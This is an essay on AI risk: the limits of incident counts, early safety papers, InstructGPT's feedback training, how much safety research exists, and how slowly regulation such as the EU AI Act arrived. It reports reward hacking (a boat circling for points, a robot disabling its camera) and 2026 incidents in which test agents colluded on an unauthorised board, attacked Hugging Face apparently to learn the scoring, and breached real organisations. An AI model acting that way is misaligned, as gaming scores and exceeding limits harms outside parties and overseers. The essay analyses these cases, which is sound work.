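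AI incident databases are useful for learning how AI fails, but they cannot measure how dangerous it is. Their counts overstate growth because more reporters covering AI will find more incidents in later years. Many harms also never make the news, so Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the true number is probably higher. The editors revise the counts for past years as new reports arrive. A raw count also treats all incidents alike. The health-care algorithm affected millions of people, yet it can count as one incident, the same as a chatbot that insults a single user.

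### What a rate per use would need

AI has no measure of harm comparable to aviation's deaths per passenger mile. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in that rate since 1970. To calculate a similar rate for AI, researchers would need a single definition of harm, mandatory reporting by companies, and a record of how much people used each system. They would also need to know how often people cause harm when doing the same job without AI. For driving, that human rate is high. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB reported 36,560 deaths on American roads in 2018 and linked most of them to human error.

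Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver stays responsible, came closest to meeting these conditions by 2022. In June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to report certain crashes in which such a system had been on in the 30 seconds before the crash. The regulator's first figures, published a year later, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes. Teslas accounted for 273 of them, or 70%.

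NHTSA warned against using these figures to compare companies, because it did not know how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system switched on. Tesla also received crash data from its cars automatically, while some other carmakers might learn of a crash only if a customer complained. A company with better crash records could therefore appear to have more dangerous cars.

Tesla did publish a rate of its own. For the second quarter of 2021, it claimed one crash for every 4.41 million miles driven with its Autopilot system and one for every 1.2 million miles without it. But drivers used Autopilot mainly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose that cars crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every million miles in towns, with or without Autopilot. If people use it only on motorways and divide their other driving equally between the two, their crash rate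 without it will be

½ × (1/4 + 1) = 0.625 crashes per million miles

That is one crash every 1.6 million miles, so Autopilot would appear to make driving two and a half times safer even if it had no effect. To find its real effect, researchers would need to compare similar drivers and cars on the same roads, but NHTSA's order did not collect the mileage data for that. Other uses of AI are even harder to measure, because chatbot conversations and decisions about benefit claims have no agreed unit comparable to a mile.

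## Which further risks were foreseen, and did safety research keep up?

Before 2023, researchers also warned of harm that AI might do later, which incident counts don't cover, and most of them explained how it would come about. By late 2026 many of these warnings had come true, some later than expected, but the worst had not. Safety research grew quickly but still made up at most a few percent of AI research. Its biggest practical success before ChatGPT also made language models much easier to sell.

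### Accidents that nobody intends

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five causes of AI accidents that engineers could already study. It defined an accident as harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and used an office-cleaning robot as its running example. Amodei and colleagues wanted to discuss accidents without starting from imagined superintelligent machines.

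| Problem | What the robot might do | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest route | The goal leaves out other things people care about |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess, or switch off its own camera, so that it sees no mess | The robot can satisfy the stated goal without doing the job |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers | People cannot check every decision |
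| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things, and some are dangerous |
| Distributional shift | Use its office habits on a factory floor | Conditions differ from those in training |

The obvious remedies also go wrong. A robot that loses points whenever the room changes will also try to stop people from changing it. Researchers could instead penalise the robot for having influence, measured by how many different outcomes its actions can reliably produce. But a button that cuts off power to a million homes adds little to that measure, because it offers only two outcomes. The robot might even smash a vase to remove the option of breaking it later, since having fewer options would lower its penalty.

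#### The boat that never finished

Later that year, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case of reward hacking. OpenAI had trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by rewarding it for points. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a program with a high score would be racing well. The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored 20% more on average than human players.

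Some invented figures show why this pays. If a boat can hit 20 targets worth 100 points each in a two-minute race, finishing earns 2,000 points. If a circle takes 12 seconds and hits three targets, two minutes of circling earns 3,000. DeepMind (2020) explains that extra rewards along the way can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. In its simplest version, the reward for each move is

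reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

where Φ measures how far along the course the boat is. A boat that goes round in a circle ends up where it started, so its rewards add up to zero.

That solves the problem for a race, where distance along the course is easy to measure, but not for tasks where nobody can write down what progress means. OpenAI said, more generally, that developers often reward something easy to measure rather than what they want. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness had the same fault.

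Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as AI systems became more independent. A person can catch the mistakes of a program that only makes recommendations, but a program that acts directly may do damage before anyone can step in. Most AI products of the following six years made suggestions, sorted things or wrote text, so several of the five problems could still seem theoretical in 2022.

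### Deliberate misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) considered how people might use AI to do harm. The report came out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford and covered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years. It predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace.

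Spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message written for one particular person, shows how lower costs can create new victims. Suppose that researching and writing one message costs a criminal $20 of labour, and that one message in 100 succeeds. The crime pays only if a successful message brings in more than

$20 / 0.01 = $2,000

If software cuts the cost to 10 cents, the threshold falls to $10. Criminals who once had to choose between a few careful attacks and many crude ones can then send careful messages to almost anyone. (The figures are invented, but the trade-off between scale and quality is the one Brundage and colleagues described.)

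They also worried about physical attacks, for example by swarms of thousands of tiny drones, and about political uses such as mass surveillance and targeted propaganda. They did not claim to know whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

The report probably influenced how developers released their models. It suggested that researchers assess risks before publishing their work and that people access systems through a central provider. OpenAI took the first approach with GPT-2 a year later and the second with GPT-3. Three of the report's contributors worked at OpenAI, and Miles Brundage later helped write the company's account of GPT-2's release.

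In 2022 another group of researchers warned that software for discovering medicines could also be used to find toxic substances. As with phishing, a useful ability could also help people with bad intentions, and making the software more accurate would not remove the danger.

### Faults in language models

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, argued that language models string together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. It warned that readers supply the meaning themselves, so they may trust fluent text that has no meaning behind it. The paper also objected to the energy used in training and to collections of web text that are too large for anyone to check and overrepresent some groups' views. Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, lost her job in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper. She said Google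 had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

#### One model, many products

That same year, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, looked at what happens when many products share a model. Any fault in the model can pass into all of them. The paper introduced the name "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that other people then adapt to particular tasks. By 2021 nearly all the best language systems were adaptations of a few such models, and Google's search engine relied partly on one of them, BERT.

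Sharing a model does not necessarily increase the average number of faulty products, but it makes them fail together. Suppose that any model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that ten companies each build a product. If they train their own models independently, one product in ten will be faulty on average, and the chance that all ten are faulty is

0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If all ten adapt the same model, an average of one product in ten is still faulty, but there is a 10% chance that every product is. A hospital that switched suppliers to escape the flaw would get the same flaw in the next product.

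Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that one improvement to a shared model can also benefit every product built on it. This works best when the developer runs the model itself and can replace it for everyone. Companies that have downloaded open weights must each install the improved version, and some never will.

The researchers were more worried because nobody understood these models well. GPT-3's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt had surprised people, and an unexpected fault could spread just as widely as an unexpected ability.

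#### DeepMind's list of 21 risks

The most systematic list came from DeepMind, which was itself building large language models. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six groups: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private information, false information, malicious use, harm from conversation with human-like programs, and wider effects on jobs, access and the environment. It classified each risk as observed or anticipated.

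A year before ChatGPT, researchers warned that people might overestimate a program that converses like a human and use it unsafely. They also explained why false statements would be hard to eliminate. A language model learns which words are likely to follow others, which gives it no dependable way to tell a true sentence from a common false one.

Weidinger and colleagues noted that reducing one risk can increase another. For example, training a model to avoid toxic language can make it worse at handling the language of some social groups. They deliberately left out the benefits of language models, so their list of risks doesn't show whether the models do more harm than good. They also left out superintelligence and any danger that depended on abilities several years away.

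### Present harm or loss of control?

By then, people who worried about AI had split into two loose camps. One prioritized present harms, such as biased decisions, false information and surveillance. The other prioritized the risk of losing control, where future systems might pursue goals nobody intended and people might be unable to stop them.

The first camp thought that talk of future catastrophe distracted from people AI was already hurting. It also thought such talk excused companies by treating AI as a force of its own, when managers had decided what data to use and where to install the system. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors made this case in March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Researchers could also measure and correct harm that had already happened, but they could not run similar studies of machines that did not exist.

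The second camp replied that researchers were already working on present harms. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gave deepfake detection and the reliability of driverless cars as examples, and argued that scientists should also prepare for unlikely but extreme outcomes. This camp thought waiting for measurements made sense only if society could recover from the first failure. The concern extended beyond a small group, since the median AI researcher in the 2022 survey put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5%.

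The argument continued after ChatGPT. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to assess risks in public, cites a Nature editorial titled *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* and a response titled *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*.

Each camp was right about a weakness in the other's approach. Studies of present harm provide little evidence about systems with new abilities, and predictions of catastrophe are hard to test before it is too late. But the camps disagreed more about priorities than about how AI fails. The boat and the health-care algorithm both did well on a measure that was a poor substitute for the real goal. A way to find such flawed measures in advance would have helped both camps.

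Some researchers didn't belong to a camp. Amodei and colleagues thought extreme scenarios made discussions of accidents needlessly speculative, but they expected the same technical problems to become more important as AI advanced. Brundage and colleagues thought accidents and algorithmic bias had drawn attention away from deliberate attacks.

### InstructGPT: a safety method that improved the product

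OpenAI had suggested human feedback as a remedy for the boat's behaviour, because a person watching it go in circles would know at once that something was wrong. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

#### How the training worked

OpenAI trained InstructGPT much as it later trained ChatGPT. It hired 40 contractors to write sample answers to about 13,000 requests and to rank several of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of four replies contains six comparisons between pairs, so it gives the trainers much more information than a single score.

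The reward model learns from these rankings to give each reply a score r. The scores predict which of two replies a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people will prefer A, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the replies people preferred get high probabilities. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so even a perfect reward model could not have predicted every choice.

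In the last step, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 new requests and learned to increase

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the request, y is the reply, π is the probability that the model now gives that reply, and π₀ is the probability that it did so before this step. The second term penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could, like the boat in the lagoon, find strange replies that the reward model scored highly but people disliked.

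#### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples that helped it follow instructions.

The raters worked for OpenAI, and their preferences had shaped the training. But other raters who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. Raters also preferred it on requests that customers had sent to GPT-3, so the result did not depend on requests from people who already liked InstructGPT.

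Raters liked the 1.3-billion-parameter model's replies because they did what the raters had asked. This does not mean that the model had more knowledge, and it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size in a test of truthfulness.

The effects on safety were mixed. On tasks that required using only the supplied information, the InstructGPT models invented facts in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no fewer without that request, and when asked to be toxic, they were much more so than GPT-3. They were also no less biased than GPT-3.

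Training on human feedback had a problem similar to the boat's, because the ratings were still a substitute for what people wanted, though a better one than any score OpenAI could have written by hand. OpenAI instructed its contractors to reward modesty about uncertain claims, and the model sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before adding that it had no scientific evidence for them.

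#### Why it sold

About 57% of customers' requests to the model were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, while about 18% were for classification or question answering, which academic benchmarks favoured. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, said that when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might add similar requests about gravity or the Big Bang, as if completing a list on a web page, while InstructGPT explained the landing.

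OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default for customers after more than a year of trials, and called it the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. The further training that turned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' purposes, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Part of that spending went on reducing the "alignment tax", the loss of other abilities when a model learns to follow instructions, by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step.

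The commercial incentive for such work covers only the parts of safety that paying customers notice. They noticed when a model ignored their instructions, but would rarely notice if it treated one group of people worse than another. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a business might even want a model that keeps people on its website longer than is good for them. OpenAI also warned that a more obedient model could be easier to misuse.

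The method did little to address the concerns of the loss-of-control camp. Raters who can choose between two short stories or two explanations of the Moon landing still cannot reliably rank answers they don't understand, which was the oversight problem described in 2016. Ouyang and colleagues accepted that improving current models did not directly deal with problems that would appear only in systems more capable than people, though they thought practical experience would help.

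### How much safety research was there?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts about 45,000 safety articles published between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of AI research.

This 2% includes much more than work on preventing catastrophe. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, it covers alignment, robustness, bias, and methods for explaining how a system reached a decision. It generally leaves out research on privacy and public policy. It also leaves out research agendas, so *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would probably not count as AI safety research. A trained program sorted the articles, and ETO warns that the program makes mistakes.

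Far fewer papers count as safety research under a narrower definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify nearly 56,000 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences. It counted only work on advanced models and misalignment as safety, and put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories. Nine papers from 2019 qualified.

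| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI articles, broad definition | 2018 to 2023 | About 2% |
| Share of papers at three conferences, narrow definition | 2019 | 0.3% |
| The same, with one of the conferences still to come | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Full-time staff at AI safety organisations | 2022 | About 400 |
| The same | 2025 | About 1,100 |

The conference figures leave out blog posts, reports and workshop papers, where much safety research appears, so the field was larger in 2019 than the count of nine papers suggests. Some of the later growth may have occurred because researchers became more willing to submit such work to conferences.

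The number of safety researchers is also hard to count. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives a figure of about 400 for 2022, made up of roughly 300 technical researchers and 100 people working on subjects such as policy. Readers immediately argued over it, and one said that a policy centre on the list had far fewer safety researchers than estimated. The count for 2025 gives 600 technical and 500 other staff. It lists ten people at a Berkeley research centre where a member counted about 18, and 25 at a Cambridge centre where a member thought that perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. Both counts also miss people who work on safety in ordinary university departments or companies.

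These uncertainties could change the totals by a factor of two or more, but safety research would still be a small share of AI research. Even by the broad definition, it made up about 2%. The two camps competed for attention within a small field, and both would have gained more from a larger share of AI research than from taking work from each other.

#### Did it keep up?

ETO found that the annual number of safety articles rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, equivalent to doubling about every 29 months, with an especially large jump in 2023. But research on AI in general also grew quickly, and safety remained a small share of the total.

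Safety research did not necessarily have to grow as fast as training compute, which doubled about every six months. A model trained with ten times the compute does not have ten times as many faults, and one good method can work on many models. A better test than comparing growth rates is whether researchers had solved the known problems by the time companies released products with those problems.

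By that test, safety research had fallen behind by the end of 2022. InstructGPT had made models follow instructions more reliably, but ChatGPT still invented facts, a problem people had warned about in 2021. Robustness had improved more slowly than forecasters predicted, and nobody had a reliable way to check work that was too difficult for human raters. The whole field had only about 300 technical staff, though more researchers might not have solved these problems in time.

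### How the warnings had fared by late 2026

The most serious test of the warning about accidents came when AI agents began to act on computer systems by themselves. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

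That month Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

These incidents show that agents pursuing a goal inside a test can do damage outside it. But the developers had asked the agents to practise hacking, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary office task would break into anything. The attack on Hugging Face was far more harmful than circling a lagoon, although the agents again seem to have put the score ahead of the intended task. People regained control in each case, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about a permanent loss of control.

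GPT-2 is at the other extreme. OpenAI delayed its release for fear of fake news and abuse, but in 2019 it found almost no concrete plans to misuse the model, and no large propaganda campaign based on it has come to light since. The evidence that GPT-2 caused harm is very weak, though the fear was more reasonable for the stronger models that followed.

| Warning | What had happened by late 2026 | Result |
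|---|---|---|
| AI will earn its score in ways nobody intended (2016) | Agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn about a test's scoring | Borne out |
| AI will help criminals impersonate people (2018) | In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues | Borne out |
| AI will automate hacking (2018) | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a state-backed group had used its model for most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations | Borne out |
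| People will rely on fluent falsehoods (2021) | In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases invented by ChatGPT | Borne out |
| One model's flaws will spread to many products (2021) | Many products share a few models, but no inherited flaw is known to have caused a disaster | Partly |
| Automated propaganda will distort politics (2018) | Propagandists use language models, but there is little evidence that they have decided an election | Partly |
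| Attackers will use swarms of thousands of tiny drones (2018) | No such attack is known | Not so far |
| Drug-discovery software will help people make toxic weapons (2022) | No such attack is known | Not so far |
| People will permanently lose control of AI | Agents have exceeded their limits, but people have stopped them | Not so far |

This table makes the warnings look more accurate than a proper forecasting contest would. Most came without a probability, and a broad claim such as "AI will help criminals" counts as borne out after one good example. Some warnings may also have prevented the harm they described, for instance by persuading companies to restrict access to their models. The three that have not come true describe rare and extreme events, so a few years without one are weak evidence against them.

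Several warnings were right about the kind of harm but too early about when it would happen. Brundage and colleagues were looking about five years ahead, to early 2023, but the fraud in Hong Kong came one year after that, and the largely automated hacking campaign came nearly three years after. Someone who checked their report when ChatGPT appeared could have concluded that it was exaggerated.

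## How quickly did governments respond?

When ChatGPT appeared, no large democracy had a general law on AI. China had written rules for two kinds of AI product, and some American cities had banned their own departments from using face recognition. The European Union had been working on its AI Act for almost three years, but EU officials could not fine the developer of a model like the one behind ChatGPT until nearly four years later.

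### Why law falls behind

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that while a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and change has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his summary, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". This problem is now called Collingridge's dilemma.

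Some AI systems were easier to correct after release than others. Stability AI could not change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded, but the developer of a health-care algorithm that predicted costs could still correct it after it had affected millions of patients.

Legal scholars also write about the "pacing problem", which is that technology changes faster than legislatures, regulators and courts do. As a result, some products fall under rules written for something else, or under no rules at all. A faster legislature will help if the law is merely slow, but it may pass the wrong law if nobody yet knows what the harm will be.

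*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares Collingridge's dilemma with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation, and finds that governments often overcame it. Countries allowed millions of polluting cars onto the road, but later brought their emissions under control. Governments also managed nuclear power and aviation well, although nobody could foresee every failure. A small number of skilled organisations ran the equipment and could build in several layers of protection.

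The article predicts more trouble with technologies that have vague boundaries, such as AI. When one name covers many different things, a law may restrict harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. In 2022, the term "AI" covered both spam filters and ChatGPT. But only a few companies could train the largest models, so governments could have supervised that part of AI much more easily than the rest.

### The EU AI Act

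In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted an AI strategy but planned no new regulation. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, had only just begun to apply. Smuha (2025) writes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that the Commission changed its mind because its expert group found gaps in existing law, campaigners demanded binding rules, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission also feared that member states would pass conflicting laws.

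The table counts calendar months from the Commission's proposal. The dates when the rules apply come from Article 113 of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026.

| Date | Step | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | The Commission outlines a possible law in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* | −14 |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 2022 | The Council, which represents national governments, adopts its position | 20 |
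| December 2023 | The Council and the European Parliament reach a compromise | 32 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40 |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI begin to apply | 46 |
| August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models take on their first duties | 52 |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to investigate and fine those developers | 64 |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring | 80 |
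| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys | 88 |

The Act sorts AI mainly by how people use it. It bans a few uses, such as recognising employees' emotions at work. It allows high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, if the developer manages the risks, checks the quality of its data, keeps records and lets people oversee the system. Some other systems only have to meet transparency requirements, and most face no new requirements.

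#### The models missing from the first draft

The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. This works badly for a language model, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, although GPT-3 had been released nearly a year earlier. A company that sold a hiring program built on such a model would have had legal duties, but the model's developer would not.

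The Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. According to its press release (*Council of EU*, 2022), some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose AI that became part of such a system. They would not apply directly, but a later act would specify how to apply them, after a consultation and a detailed study of the effects.

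Governments could hardly have drafted these provisions in six days, so they must have noticed the gap before ChatGPT's release and put off deciding how to fill it. ChatGPT made further delay difficult. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

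#### Sixty-four months in compute doublings

The EU took 64 months to get from a proposal to the power to fine the developers of these models. If training compute doubles every six months, in that time it grows by a factor of

2^(64/6) ≈ 1,600

At the slower rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for the largest models before 2022, the factor is about 90. Either way, the technology changed greatly between when officials began and when they gained their powers over it.

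The comparison is only an illustration, because more compute does not make every rule out of date. A label saying that a picture is fake is as useful when a large model made the picture as when a small one did. Rules that contain a technical figure go out of date faster. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is four times what Google used for PaLM in 2022. If training compute doubled every six months, the largest models would reach that figure within about a year of PaLM. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which partly solves the problem.

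#### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect that delayed them by 16 months and delayed the duties for regulated products by a year, from August 2027 to August 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the duties were delayed because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

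The EU had already decided which uses were risky and what developers should do about them, but it had not finished the administrative work, so this delay has little to do with Collingridge's dilemma.

The postponement's effects can also last longer than 16 months. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For other buyers, the exemption has no end date, so a developer has a reason to sell early and then avoid significant design changes.

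#### What the new powers amount to

Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the EU AI Act from August 2025, but the European Commission could not penalise breaches until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained this power.

The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Some concerned safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI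 Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq).

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those claims. Asking questions is a normal first step for a regulator, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission's powers will change what companies do.

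### Faster routes

| Measure | Proposed | Binding | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to report crashes | No public draft | July 2021 | Under 1 after it was issued |
| San Francisco's ban on face recognition | January 2019 | Mid-2019 | About 5 |
| China's rules on recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 7 |
| China's rules on synthetic media | January 2022 | January 2023 | 12 |
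| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 64 |
| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | January 2012 | May 2018 | 76 |

#### China

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, led the work on both sets of rules, which did not need parliamentary approval. The rules on recommendation algorithms cover software that chooses what people see in a video feed or an online shop. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and must not use algorithms to charge some customers unreasonably more than others. Companies able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator, which published a first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022.

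The rules on synthetic media require labels on realistic fake images, audio and video. Anyone who offers a tool for editing people's faces or voices must tell users to get those people's consent. The rules also cover programs that write text or converse like a human. The regulator and two ministries signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Chinese government wanted control over speech as well as safety, which helps explain why it moved quickly. Its rules on recommendations require companies to promote "mainstream values". The rules on synthetic media were not enough, and China added separate rules for generative AI in August 2023. Each set of rules covered one kind of product, so officials could add new rules without renegotiating the existing ones. The EU put nearly everything into one law and had to negotiate it all at once.

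#### Crash reports and city bans

In June 2021, the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered carmakers to report crashes involving driver assistance or self-driving systems. They had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. The order came 39 months after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. NHTSA could have acted sooner, because it issued the order using powers that Congress had given it decades earlier.

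In May 2019, eight months before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Oakland and Boston passed similar bans. San Francisco's police said they were not using the technology at the time. Collingridge would have expected a ban to be easy in that case, because nobody had to give up an established tool.

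San Francisco's ban on face recognition was clumsy. It covered phones that city employees unlocked with their faces, and the supervisors had to amend it within months to allow them. New Orleans, which banned police use of face recognition in 2020, loosened its ban in 2022 amid concern about violent crime. A city ban also protects people only from that city's own departments.

#### Laws that already existed

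On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data-protection authority used the GDPR to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after explaining more clearly how it used people's data, giving them a way to object and asking users to confirm their age.

The GDPR was available in 2023 only because the EU had started work on it eleven years earlier. It took longer than the AI Act to go from proposal to application. A broad law can therefore be slow to pass and still allow a quick response to products that legislators did not foresee.

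Regulators still have to notice the problem and be able to enforce the law against whoever is responsible. In December 2021, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits scandal, eight years after tax officials began using their risk model. In 2022, the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million. The American company had collected billions of photographs of faces from the web and denied that European law applied to it.

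Medical-device law had similar gaps. It required the maker of IDx-DR to prove that its eye test worked before selling it, but hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without such a review. In September 2022, after researchers had shown how many patients Epic's model missed, the FDA published guidance that treated sepsis-prediction software as a medical device.

### Advice without penalties

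The US government relied mainly on advice. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles were that AI systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate and should protect people's data, and that people should know when a system affects them and be able to turn to a human instead. The document created no new legally enforceable rights.

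The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two years after Congress asked for it. It advises organisations to give someone responsibility for risk, work out whom a system could affect, measure the risks and then deal with them. The advice was sensible, since Uber's self-driving division had done little of this before the crash in Arizona. But it was voluntary, and a company with no safety department seems unlikely to follow it.

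Voluntary documents are easier to update than laws. NIST added guidance on generative AI to its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2024, just before the EU AI Act entered into force. Legislators can also give such guidance some legal weight later, as Colorado did in a 2024 law that offered companies a legal defence if they followed the framework.

### Counting laws

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) searched the legislative records of 127 countries for new laws containing the words "artificial intelligence". It found one in 2016 and 37 in 2022. The annual count doubled about every 14 months, faster than AI investment or reported incidents. However, it started at one, and the 2022 figure is still fewer than one new law for every three countries.

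The figure measures legislators' interest in AI much better than their control over it. It includes an American law of October 2022 that required AI training for federal staff who buy technology but placed no limits on AI systems. It leaves out the GDPR, which regulators used to interrupt ChatGPT, because that law does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Because the search covered only national legislation, it also missed the crash-reporting order, the city bans and the Chinese regulator's rules. The count therefore omits most of the measures that restricted AI before 2023.

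### Was it right to wait?

The argument for waiting is that an early law may regulate the wrong things, and the first draft of the EU's AI Act supports this argument. The draft did not address general-purpose models, which became the most important kind of AI within two years. Its definition of AI was also so broad that it could have covered ordinary statistical software, and the Council narrowed it to separate AI from simpler programs. If the EU had passed the draft within a year, the law would have burdened some harmless products and placed no duties on the developer of GPT-4.

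But legislators can correct such mistakes. The amending law of 2026 came less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, and it also shows that the EU can move quickly when it wants to. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, after sexual images made with its Grok chatbot appeared there. By July the EU had passed a ban on AI systems that make images of child abuse or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban applies from December 2026.

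But the harm predated 2026. Deeptrace had counted thousands of pornographic deepfakes in 2019, before the Commission published its White Paper. The amending law refers to the spread of such tools since the EU adopted the AI Act. That spread explains the urgency, but not why the Act originally had no such ban. Other laws, including criminal law, already covered some of this conduct.

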